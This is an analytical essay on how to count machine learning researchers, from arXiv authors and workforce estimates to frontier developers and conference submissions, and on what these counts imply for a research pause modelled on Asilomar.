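# Measuring the Size and Layers of the Machine Learning Research Community

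## What is being counted, and why the number matters for restraint

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program acquires a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its researchers work in universities, companies and government laboratories, or alone. Nobody keeps a register of them, so any figure for their number depends on what the person counting chose to look for. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked people who wrote computer science papers on arXiv, a free online repository, and its counts for 2025 add up to about 309,000. AI-related subfields accounted for about 70 percent of the growth in those papers since the early 2010s. By contrast, only a few organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models.

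The contrast matters for whether researchers could delay a dangerous capability through restraint, meaning choosing not to do, publish or release research that they could. Restraint would be close to hopeless if 300,000 people all had to hold back, but if only a few companies had to, it would be a hard but conceivable negotiation. Which case is closer to the truth depends on what everyone outside those companies could do on their own, which a headcount alone does not show.

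### Papers, training runs and weights

A machine learning paper is a written account of a method, an experiment or a proof. It usually has several authors; the average computer science paper on arXiv now has nearly five. Authors often post a paper online before anyone has reviewed it, and this version is called a preprint. They may also send it to a conference, where other researchers read it and recommend whether to accept it. A paper sent to a conference is called a conference submission, whether or not it is accepted.

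Li and colleagues count a preprint once, in the year of its first version, however often the authors revise it. They count a submission to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whether or not the conference accepts it, and a formal publication when DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, lists it. One piece of work can appear in all three counts, so their sum can include it three times.

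A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates from the research group Epoch AI of the cost of training three generations of OpenAI's models: about $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. A university department could have paid for the GPT-2 run. All three models are old now, and the figures exclude the cost of building the computing cluster.

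When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model becomes open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, run it on suitable hardware and train it further. The developer cannot recall the copies. Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it, and restraint can succeed or fail at either point. If even one team publishes its weights, everyone who can afford to run the model gains the capability.

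### Group size and restraint

Researchers who hold back bear the disadvantage themselves, while everyone benefits from the delay, including those who kept working. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It gets worse as a group grows, because each member has less effect on the outcome and defectors are harder to spot. Five laboratory heads can meet, agree on a text and question any of them who stops communicating. A group of 300,000 authors is too large to meet, has nobody who could sign on its behalf, and would not notice if a few hundred members kept working.

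Suppose, as a rough model, that each member of a group has a 99 percent chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members keep it is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 95 percent for 5 members and 24 percent for 140. For 300,000 members, it is a decimal point followed by more than 1,300 zeros. Real people are not independent, because they watch each other, and a promise is easier to keep when most colleagues visibly keep it. The larger flaw in the calculation is that it requires everyone to keep the promise. A single defector can end a pause if they have the means to do what the others have given up, but a pause can survive defectors who lack those means.

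The standard example of a small group holding back comes from biology. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that the moratorium was "universally observed". In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to resume the work under safeguards. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that only four or five people voted against the final statement.

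About 140 is a fair estimate of the attendance, though accounts differ a little. Fredrickson writes of about 150 molecular biologists, but his appendix names 144 participants, including four lawyers but not counting the press. Time's *DOOMSDAY* gives 134 scientists.

The field was small enough for Berg to handle dissent personally. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford colleague, feared that the 1974 appeal would single out his line of research and threatened to publish his own letter. According to an account that Fredrickson repeats, Berg telephoned him and asked him to endorse the committee's report, and Cohen signed. In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale recalls that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work. He finds a repeat hard to imagine now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

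Asilomar had other advantages besides size. The pause lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments. The 140 were only some of the people who could have done those experiments; Berg drew up the invitation list from the field's elite, and the rest went along. Much of the American work also ran on public money, and the day after the meeting closed, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the NIH requires every institution it funds to follow the resulting guidelines, and that companies without NIH money complied voluntarily. Berg himself expected the model to fail in disputes already full of economic self-interest and ethical conflict, which is a serious reason to doubt that it would work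 for companies that sell AI models.

### The layers of the field

Whether machine learning contains a group as small as the one at Asilomar depends on how one defines the group. The table lists five layers, the test for belonging to each, and the main thing each test misses.

| Layer | Test for belonging | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published authors (active authors) | Name appears on at least one paper in a given source, field and year | People who build systems and publish nothing |
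| AI development workers | Job contributes directly to designing, training, tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems | Students and others who do such work outside a job |
| Organisations that train large models | Has completed a training run above a stated amount of compute | Developers whose efficient methods keep them below the line |
| Frontier developers | Has trained a frontier model and could train another | Organisations with the chips and staff that have not yet tried |
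| Core staff of frontier developers | The developer could not carry out its next frontier training run without them | Replaceable staff whose work still speeds things up |

The layers overlap but do not nest neatly. An engineer at a frontier developer may never publish, and a prolific author may have no access to large computers. The wider field means everyone who does machine learning research outside the frontier developers.

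Estimates of the number of AI development workers can differ more than fiftyfold depending on the definition. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that the United States had about 519,000 such workers in March 2026, but nearly 28 million under an older definition that included whole occupations. The newer definition depends on whether a role contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems and whether it requires technical AI skills. A role that clearly contributes counts regardless of the skills it requires, so a project manager on a development team is included. If the contribution is doubtful, the role counts only if it certainly requires technical AI skills.

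A test for organisations that train large models needs a threshold, and most existing policy sets it in training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the reasons: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the operator of a computing facility may be able to verify it. The report also acknowledges that models for text, images and other kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, and that compute is a weak guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because as algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less and less compute.

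"Frontier" is a looser term still. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given date, so the count depends on how near a model must be. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, uses a sample of 164 frontier models for 2025, including 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts "notable" models for the same year and puts the United States ahead, with 59 to China's 35. Neither list is limited to the few models that set the pace, and treating the developers of all 164 as parties to a pause would include far too many.

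Compute is the best single marker of the top layers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that most progress at the frontier of large language models came from increases in training compute, with only modest contributions from shared algorithmic progress or developer-specific techniques. Below the frontier, technical progress mattered more. A clever group with little compute may therefore do a great deal with smaller models but still be unable to take the lead.

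Core staff matter for a different reason. They are the people a frontier developer could not replace, and they could hold back even if their employer did not want them to. They are hard to identify from outside, and there are far fewer of them than of the lawyers, salespeople and many engineers whom the developer could replace within months.

Chip and cloud suppliers are outside these layers, but they are a control point because a few of them can allow or block training by many others. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60 percent and reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips. In cloud computing, three companies hold a combined 63 percent, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. The cloud companies may lose some of their control if developers learn to train one model across many scattered sites with little communication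 between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects such methods to let more actors do advanced training, but expects the largest cloud companies to stay ahead because they can adopt the same methods and own far more chips. Suppliers also have little control over chips that a developer already owns.

### Choosing a count to fit its purpose

Which layer to count depends on the purpose, so none of them is the true size of the field. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind the workforce estimates, argued in April 2026 that counts of the "AI workforce" often fail to distinguish people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change. Someone planning courses for office workers may want the widest of these groups, while measuring a country's capacity to develop AI requires counting only the builders.

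A conference organiser short of reviewers needs to know how many active authors there are. Li and colleagues point out that when submissions grow because more people are writing, the supply of possible reviewers grows too. Two large conferences, ICML 2026 and ICLR 2027, have adopted rules that require submitting authors to review in return. A figure in the hundreds of thousands suits this purpose, once the organiser has narrowed it to the conference's subject and to people with enough experience. Access to large computers hardly matters, because a person who has never trained a large model can still find an error in a proof.

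A count of the outsiders who could check a frontier developer's claims would exclude most published authors. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without industrial-scale compute can study smaller models and efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems.

Judging whether a pause would hold also requires knowing how many teams could carry on without the others. Suppose ten organisations can train a frontier model and nine of them stop. That ninety percent compliance may barely delay the capability the pause is meant to hold back if the tenth organisation has its own chips, staff and methods, but it could cause a long delay if the tenth had relied on results the other nine published. The count should exclude teams that only adapt other people's open-weight models, at least until somebody releases weights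 close to that capability.

The tally must also include organisations that are behind today but would catch up if the leaders paused. Size is a poor way to identify them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer that built hugely influential models, and warns that thresholds based on a developer's properties can miss such key players.

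## Counting the people who publish

Published authors are the easiest layer to count because papers list their authors. But one set of arXiv records gives totals for computer science ranging from 68,000 to 788,000, depending on how recently and how regularly a person must have published. Anyone counting them has to choose a source of papers, the subjects to include, and a period, work out which names belong to the same person, and decide whether one paper is enough.

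### Choosing a source

arXiv is the most convenient source. Its records are free to download, and each one gives the authors and a date. It leaves out anyone who publishes only in journals or at conferences. For 2010 to 2025, Li and colleagues found 852,481 computer science papers on arXiv and 5,084,864 formal publications in DBLP, about six times as many. The gap is probably narrower in machine learning, where posting a preprint is routine, but an arXiv total is still not a total for the whole field.

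arXiv also exaggerates growth. Between 2010 and 2023 the yearly number of computer science papers there grew 12.3-fold, while formal publications in DBLP only doubled. Some of the difference comes from established researchers who took up preprints: the share of active DBLP authors with a linked arXiv paper rose by 25 percentage points. A change in arXiv's rules can move the count too. Since January 2026, automatic permission to post in a subject area has required both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in that area, and anyone else needs a personal endorsement. If fewer new authors appear in 2026, the rule may be the reason.

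DBLP covers formal publications much better but indexes them slowly. Li and colleagues ended their main DBLP comparison at 2023 because records for later years were still arriving.

OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 260 million research publications, covers far more than computer science. Stanford HAI used it for the AI Index and found about 258,000 English-language AI publications for 2024. Around 124,000 appeared in journals and only about 63,000 in repositories such as arXiv. About 39 percent of the 2024 publications had no known country, so a count by country would cover only the other 61 percent.

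Conference records give the smallest totals. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, less than half the number Stanford HAI found in OpenAlex for 2024 alone. A conference list is useful for counting only people whose work has passed competitive review. It excludes capable researchers whose papers reviewers rejected and those who never submitted.

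### Choosing subjects and a period

Every arXiv paper has one or more subject labels. Li and colleagues use eight of them to define a field they call Broad AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language, information retrieval, robotics, multi-agent systems, and neural and evolutionary computing. A paper with any of these labels counts, even if its main subject is physics. Between 2010 and 2025, this definition covers 542,584 papers by 569,869 distinct authors. Including all 40 computer science labels raises the number of authors to 787,999.

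Adding up the author counts for different fields overstates the number of people, because some publish in more than one field. The counts for computer science, mathematics and physics sum to about 1.99 million, but they include only 1.64 million different people.

Counting AI publications in OpenAlex requires another method. Stanford HAI used a program to match the titles and abstracts of computer science publications to a list of 2,369 AI topics. Unlike arXiv labels, which depend on how authors want to present their work, this method depends on the words they use, so it can count a marginal paper because of its fashionable vocabulary.

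Neither method separates people who develop machine learning from people who apply it to another science. In 2024 alone, 26,104 people posted their first arXiv computer science paper after publishing only in other fields. About 40 percent came from the life sciences and medicine, and 35 percent from engineering. The number of newcomers from other fields was 20 times as large as in 2010, while the number of newcomers who had already published in computer science had grown about sevenfold.

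A survey of how science uses machine learning should include a radiologist who trains a model to find tumours, but an estimate of how many people could advance the general capability of AI systems probably should not. Subject labels don't show which papers contribute a method, but a person could read a few hundred papers chosen at random, count those that do, and scale the total by that share.

The count depends on the period at least as much as on the subject. The figure of 569,869 includes people who wrote one paper as students in 2011 and never wrote another, so it is a poor estimate of the present community. A reasonable guess for 2025 alone is something over 200,000. Broad AI accounts for 72 percent of all the computer science authors in the sixteen-year sample, and the same share of the 2025 authors would be about 223,000. The true number could be higher, because AI authors grew in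 number faster than the rest, or lower, because the 72 percent includes people who published on AI only once in sixteen years.

Yearly counts also depend on how papers are dated. Li and colleagues date a paper by its first version, while Stanford HAI dates it by its most recent. If an author posts a preprint in December 2023 and publishes it in a journal the following summer, the first method counts it in 2023 and the second in 2024.

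### Matching names to people

Counting researchers by name alone causes two opposite errors. It overcounts when one person publishes under two names, such as Maria Garcia Lopez and M. G. Lopez, and undercounts when two people publish under the same name, such as Wei Zhang.

Li and colleagues removed duplicate records and standardised accents, capitals and punctuation. They then used DBLP to merge two versions of a name, but only when at least two linked works supported the match. These steps reduced the 2025 total by 1.4 percent, or about 4,400 people.

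This is reassuring about single researchers being counted as several people, but much less so about several researchers being counted as one. Most of the steps join different spellings, which can't separate two people who spell their names identically. The 1.4 percent is also a net change, so some corrections may cancel others. Any remaining error probably makes the total too low, since many researchers share common Chinese surnames.

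Raw OpenAlex profiles are riskier to count because one person can have several. To follow careers beyond arXiv, Li and colleagues searched OpenAlex for the records of 778,676 arXiv newcomers. They matched about 96 percent of them, using shared identifiers where possible and otherwise a statistical model that compares publication histories. About 15 percent of the newcomers had more than one profile, so counting profiles would count some 120,000 of these people at least twice.

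Linking also works worst for the latest year, usually the one of most interest, because outside databases lag behind arXiv. About 11 percent of 2025 newcomers had no match, compared with 2 percent of those from earlier years. Dropping unmatched authors would make recent growth look smaller than it was.

Even when some names can't be matched, the answer can be given as a range. Li and colleagues examined how many of the people new to arXiv in 2024 had already published formally in computer science. They could check 87.1 percent of these people against DBLP, and 43.8 percent of those they checked had published before. The share for the whole group would be between 38.1 percent, if none of the unchecked people had published before, and 51.0 percent, if all of them had. Few published headcounts include such a range, though it is easy to calculate.

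### Deciding whether one paper is enough

For Li and colleagues, one paper in the year is enough. Their total for arXiv computer science in 2025 has three parts:

- 203,928 new entrants, who posted their first arXiv computer science paper after 2021
- 36,574 returning authors, who had posted before 2021 but not in 2021 itself
- 68,081 continuing authors, who posted in both 2021 and 2025

In 2025, 308,583 authors posted papers, including 68,081 who had also posted in 2021. The 2021 total was 155,620, of whom 87,539 posted nothing in 2025. A computer science researcher can be defined in several ways using these records.

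| Requirement | People |
|---|---|
| A paper in any year from 2010 to 2025 | 787,999 |
| A paper in 2021, in 2025 or in both | 396,122 |
| A paper in 2025 | 308,583 |
| A paper in 2021 and another in 2025 | 68,081 |

Requiring activity in both years removes 78 percent of the people counted for 2025. The remaining 22 percent earned about 44 percent of that year's credit under fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors.

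The rule is too strict for most purposes, though. It excludes everyone who started after 2021, even a doctoral student with ten papers, and people who happened to publish nothing in one of the two years. Such gaps are common. Among people whose first computer science paper appeared between 2010 and 2022 and had an established coauthor, 71 percent published again within three years, but only 41 percent published in the third year itself. Requiring two papers in any three-year period would be a fairer test of who is a regular researcher.

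The total for 2025 also includes roughly 120,000 people whose only computer science paper that year had at least five authors, an estimate that combines several of Li and colleagues' tables. Without them, the total would fall to about 190,000. Some contributed a dataset or a week of help, but others built the system that the paper describes, and an author list rarely shows which. Keeping or removing all of them would be equally arbitrary, so a careful count should give both totals.

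### Turnover among authors

Between 2021 and 2025, 87,539 people dropped out of the count, or 56 percent of the 2021 authors. Some may still be doing research but publishing in journals without posting preprints, working in another subject, or working for a company that keeps its research private. About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published something elsewhere, so the new entrants were not all beginners.

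About 131,000 people posted their first computer science paper on arXiv in 2025, more than four in ten of that year's authors.

Turnover on this scale would weaken any promise that depended on individuals. Even if every arXiv computer science author in 2021 had signed and kept a pledge not to work on some dangerous capability, 78 percent of active authors in 2025 would not have signed it. Organisers would have to recruit well over 100,000 new signatories every year to keep up. A condition attached to grants, jobs or publication would work better, because it would apply to each newcomer on arrival. The NIH guidelines after Asilomar worked this way for recombinant DNA.

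### More authors or more papers per author

The number of papers can rise because more people write them or because each person writes more. Li and colleagues separate the two with an equation that is true by definition:

*P* = *A* × *Q*

Here *P* is the number of papers in a year, *A* is the number of active authors, and *Q* is the average credit per author under fractional counting.

In the first year of an invented field, Ana writes one paper alone, Ana and Ben write a second, and Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva write a third. Each paper is worth one credit, split equally among its authors, so Ana gets 1 + ½ = 1.5 credits, Ben gets ½ + ¼ = 0.75, and the other three get 0.25 each. The credits add up to 3, the number of papers, and average 0.6 per author.

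The next year the field has nine authors and six papers, so the average rises to 0.667. Both factors have grown, and because they multiply, their contributions do not simply add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(*P*₂/*P*₁) = log(*A*₂/*A*₁) + log(*Q*₂/*Q*₁)

With natural logarithms this comes to 0.693 = 0.588 + 0.105. The increase in authors accounts for 0.588 ÷ 0.693, or 85 percent, of the growth, and the higher average accounts for the other 15 percent. If twelve authors had written the six papers, the average would have fallen to 0.5, the authors' share would be 126 percent, and the average's share would be minus 26 percent. A share above 100 percent means that the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers.

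Growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9 percent of the growth in arXiv computer science papers between 2022 and 2025, and higher average output per author accounted for the other 1.1 percent. When Li and colleagues repeated the calculation crediting each paper only to its first author, who in computer science has usually done most of the work, growth in the number of first authors accounted for 91.1 percent.

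The first-author figure is safer because names added further down the list cannot affect it. It still attributes nearly all the growth to more people. Adding a courtesy name to every paper would raise the number of authors and lower the average output per author, and the fractional method would count this as author growth even though nobody had done more research. Author lists have in fact grown, from an average of 2.64 names per arXiv computer science paper in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025. In DBLP, where the number of papers grew more slowly, the share of growth from 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 attributed to more authors is 134 percent under fractional counting and 105 percent with first authors only.

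Counting only first authors also gives a stricter headcount. Each has at least one paper, so they cannot outnumber the papers. Multiplying the size of each group of authors by its average credit gives about 152,000 papers for 2025, so at most half of that year's 308,583 authors can have been a first author.

The equation does not identify a cause. AI writing tools such as ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, could still have mattered even though output per author barely changed. When a tool helps someone finish a first paper, that person becomes a new author, and the calculation counts the paper under author growth.

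An average can also stay steady while the groups within it change substantially. Continuing authors' average credit rose 41 percent, from 0.699 papers in 2021 to 0.988 in 2025, but new entrants averaged only 0.328 and were so numerous that the overall average fell by 1 percent.

### A commercial count of AI talent

Stanford HAI's AI Index also counts "top AI authors and inventors". The data come from Zeki, a British company that sells information about scientists and engineers. Stanford HAI describes the people counted as having a record of new discoveries in AI, shown by research, contributions to data repositories, or new models. The dataset covers companies and universities in 21 countries but excludes China.

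For 2025, the Zeki dataset contains 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Its 21 national figures add up to about 523,000, while Stanford HAI reports that Zeki has identified 658,000 people. The other 135,000 may have moved to countries the dataset does not cover, or may have been active only in earlier years.

Zeki's total is so large partly because it carries a person's last known location and employment sector forward to the present when their career record has no end date or has not changed for some time. This avoids losing people who are slow to update their profiles, but it can also keep someone who left the field years ago. The arXiv count, by contrast, drops a person after one year without a paper. Under a rule like Zeki's, most of the 87,539 authors who dropped out of the arXiv count between 2021 and 2025 would still be included.

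The group Zeki calls "top" is also more than twice the size of the whole 2025 arXiv computer science count, so the label is used loosely. Zeki put the number of top AI scientists and engineers worldwide at 140,000 in an announcement of its *State of AI Talent 2024* report, republished by HRTech Cube. The newer figure is nearly five times as large, even without China. The field grew in between, but arXiv computer science took four years to double. Most of the increase must therefore come from a wider definition or better data collection, so the two Zeki totals are not a reliable measure of growth.

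### Lists of experts to survey

People who survey AI researchers need a list of names and addresses, and their lists are much shorter. The research group AI Impacts ran one of the best-known series of these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its *FAQ* covers the series.

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. For 2023, it selected everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that email addresses were found for 20,066 people, or 92 percent of those selected, which implies a full list of about 21,800. The 2023 survey went to more than three times as many people as the 2022 survey, so the earlier one must have gone to fewer than 6,700 people,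 and the complete two-conference list probably had no more than about 13,400.

All these numbers come from a handful of selective venues and are far below the 155,620 people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021. The numbers suit a survey of people with recent peer-reviewed work in the field, but they would be a very poor estimate of how many people do machine learning research.

Matching names to people is also a source of error here. For the 2024 round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing the 23 percent that came from people it had invited by mistake. If the whole list had the same share of mistakes, it contained about 15,300 of the intended authors. This estimate is rough because people invited by mistake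 may be more or less likely to respond than the intended authors.

Other surveys use different criteria for who counts as an expert. One group surveyed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) was the 100 most-cited AI authors of all time, according to a Microsoft database in May 2013, with living authors replacing those who had died. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the surveyor emailed 1,090 people and required only one accepted paper or one year of relevant postgraduate experience, so newcomers to the field could qualify.

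In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is evidence that the respondents resembled the people invited, but it doesn't show how closely those invited resembled the field. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey thought it probably underrepresented people at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. A headcount based on those venues would also miss these people.

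## Reading the growth of conference submissions

Reports that machine learning is growing quickly often rely on conference submissions, because organisers publish the totals and the totals keep breaking records. These totals count papers, so estimating the number of researchers requires correcting for coauthors, repeat submissions and changes in the rules. By 2026, it also required asking how many of the papers AI had written without a researcher.

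### The official totals

The table covers four large conferences, three in general machine learning (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and one in computer vision (CVPR). The NeurIPS figures are for its main track and come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The ICLR figures come from ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026), the ICML figures from ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the CVPR figures from the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Two entries are calculated from growth rates. The foundation reported a 24 percent rise on 2025 for CVPR, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a 59.8 percent rise for ICLR between 2024 and 2025.

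| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICLR 2024 | about 7,260 | – | – |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |
| CVPR 2025 | about 13,000 | – | – |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25% |

NeurIPS submissions grew by about 18 percent a year between 2020 and 2025. ICLR's grew by 60 percent and then by 68 percent, while CVPR's latest rise was 24 percent. ICLR and CVPR draw on overlapping groups of people, so a difference so large is probably partly due to where authors chose to send their papers.

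The submission total for NeurIPS 2026, which meets in December, will need careful interpretation because of a political dispute. In March 2026 the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to boycott the conference, whose handbook excluded institutions under US sanctions. According to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, NeurIPS apologised and changed the text that week. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop funding trips to the meeting and would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its own evaluations. Authors who submitted elsewhere instead would lower the NeurIPS total and raise another conference's without changing the number of researchers.

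The largest figure in circulation is an unofficial one for ICLR 2027. Hiemstra (2026) wrote on Mastodon on 8 October that the conference had received 60,000 papers, which would be about three times the 2026 total. He attached a screenshot of a post in which Denny Zhou wrote that the conference had received more submissions than in all its previous years combined. The organisers had not published a total on the conference blog by late November. They reviewed the 2026 process in March 2026, after selection had ended, so an official figure may not appear before spring 2027.

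### What organisers count as a submission

It is also unclear what the 60,000 includes. Authors register an abstract about a week before the paper is due, and some never upload a paper. Organisers later remove papers that break the format rules. The blog essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* reports over 33,000 submissions to ICML 2026, a third more than the official 24,661. Abandoned abstracts and disqualified papers probably make up most of the gap.

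If the ICLR 2027 figure is a raw count and shrinks in the same proportion, about 45,000 valid papers will remain. That would still be a 130 percent rise over the previous year's valid count, compared with 207 percent if the raw count is used.

Totals for a finished conference differ much less. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an unofficial tracker, lists 19,809 submissions against the official 19,525. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* breaks the official total into 779 desk rejections (papers that organisers turn away for breaking the rules), 5,042 papers that authors withdrew, and 13,763 that received a decision. These add up to 59 more than 19,525, but that discrepancy matters far less than the choice of denominator for the acceptance rate. ICLR accepted 27 percent of its valid submissions, but 39 percent of the papers that stayed until a decision.

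### From papers to people

Converting papers into people takes two averages:

people = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers with five authors each, and each author appears on two papers. The 50,000 names on the papers belong to 25,000 people, so there are more researchers than papers. If each author appeared on eight papers, the same 10,000 submissions would come from 6,250 people. A submission total can therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of the number of researchers, and the error can change from year to year.

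Lead authors are easier to count. In *Position*, a paper arguing that today's large conferences are unsustainable, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) counted 3,836 different first authors on 4,037 NeurIPS 2024 papers. Few people led more than one accepted paper, so the number of accepted papers is a fair estimate of the number of people who led one. This may not hold for submissions, because someone who uses AI to produce ten weak papers would appear ten times among the submissions and perhaps never among the accepted papers.

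Senior researchers put their names to more papers than they used to. Chen and colleagues divided AI publications by the number of professors in the field and found that the rate had doubled in a decade, to more than 4.5 papers per professor per year. The denominator excludes students, so the rate rises when professors take on more of them, even if nobody writes faster. The doubling can therefore be consistent with the finding that growth in arXiv papers up to 2025 came almost entirely from more authors.

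### Correcting for resubmissions

Authors often send a rejected paper straight to another conference. ICLR forbids submitting the same paper to two venues at once, but allows authors to submit a rejected paper anywhere. ICLR had finished selecting its 2026 papers by the end of March, NeurIPS accepted abstract submissions until 4 May, and ICLR took papers again in September, so a paper rejected twice could be counted in all three submission totals.

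The correction for one conference needs three quantities. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of submissions in year *t*, *a* the share that the conference accepts, and *r* the share of unaccepted papers that authors send back the next year. Last year (1 − *a*)*N*(*t* − 1) papers failed to get in, and *r*(1 − *a*)*N*(*t* − 1) of them return. The rest of this year's submissions are new:

new papers = *N*(*t*) − *r*(1 − *a*)*N*(*t* − 1)

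When volume is steady, *N*(*t* − 1) equals *N*(*t*), and the number of new papers becomes *N*(1 − *r*(1 − *a*)). With *a* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.6, new papers make up 1 − 0.6 × 0.75, or 55 percent, of submissions. The formula needs no extra term for papers on their third or fourth attempt, because last year's submissions already include them.

The return rate of 0.6 is an assumption, and it strongly affects the result. If the rate were 0.3, 77.5 percent of submissions would be new, and if it were 0.9, 32.5 percent would be.

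Resubmitted papers make up a smaller share of submissions when a conference is growing. ICLR 2025 did not accept 7,899 papers. If authors resubmitted 60 percent of them to ICLR 2026, that conference received about 4,700 resubmissions and 14,800 new papers, so 76 percent of its submissions were new. The count of unaccepted papers should include withdrawn ones, since authors who withdraw after harsh reviews may well revise and resubmit.

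The correction substantially lowers the number of papers but barely changes their growth. If the return rate was the same and ICLR accepted the same share of papers in 2024 as in 2025, about 8,600 of the 2025 submissions were new. The number of new papers therefore grew by 71 percent between 2025 and 2026, compared with 68 percent for all submissions. The growth rate changes only if authors become more or less likely to resubmit rejected papers. If *r* had risen from 0.5 to 0.7 between the two years, the number of new papers would have grown by 53 percent.

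The formula also covers only one conference, but papers move between conferences. The 2026 meetings of ICLR, ICML and CVPR left about 44,000 papers unaccepted, counting a paper once for each meeting that did not accept it. Authors could resubmit these papers to ICLR 2027, so a large part of the reported 60,000 submissions could be resubmissions. ICLR's own unaccepted papers cannot explain the jump, because even if all 14,168 had come back, nearly 46,000 submissions would have been new to the conference.

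Researchers could measure *r* for ICLR because, after decisions are made, it publishes every submission with its authors' names, even if the paper was rejected. Comparing the texts of submissions by the same authors from one year to the next would show how many rejected papers were resubmitted. Papers that moved to another conference would be harder to trace, unless that conference accepted them or also published its rejections.

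### AI-written papers as a break in the series

All these corrections assume that each submission represents roughly the same amount of a researcher's work, which was reasonable until AI systems could produce most of a paper. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR's chairs describe "paper-shaped objects" that people can now generate without being able to understand or verify the main claims. They add that much of the field's growth came before AI tools were good enough to matter. A chart of submissions should mark a break around 2026 because papers before and after it may represent different amounts of human work.

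The clearest measurement comes from the small NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track's chairs required people to write the text and allowed AI only for small changes such as copy-editing. They then ran the submissions through a detector from the company Pangram. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would desk-reject 178 papers (18.4 percent) and request evidence of substantial human work for another 123 (12.7 percent). These percentages imply about 970 submissions.

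The 18.4 percent is not a reliable estimate for the rest of the conference, because an essay is probably easier to generate than a convincing set of experiments, and the main track had a different policy on AI. A detector also can't show who had the ideas. A professor who let a chatbot write up her own argument would have broken the rule but would still belong in a count of researchers.

ICLR 2026 checked submissions for references to works that don't exist. A program compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases and web search results, and at least three people examined each paper it flagged. The chairs desk-rejected every paper confirmed to contain a fabricated reference. These papers are among the 779 desk rejections, so they made up at most 4 percent of submissions. The share of AI-written papers could be higher, because a generated paper can have accurate references.

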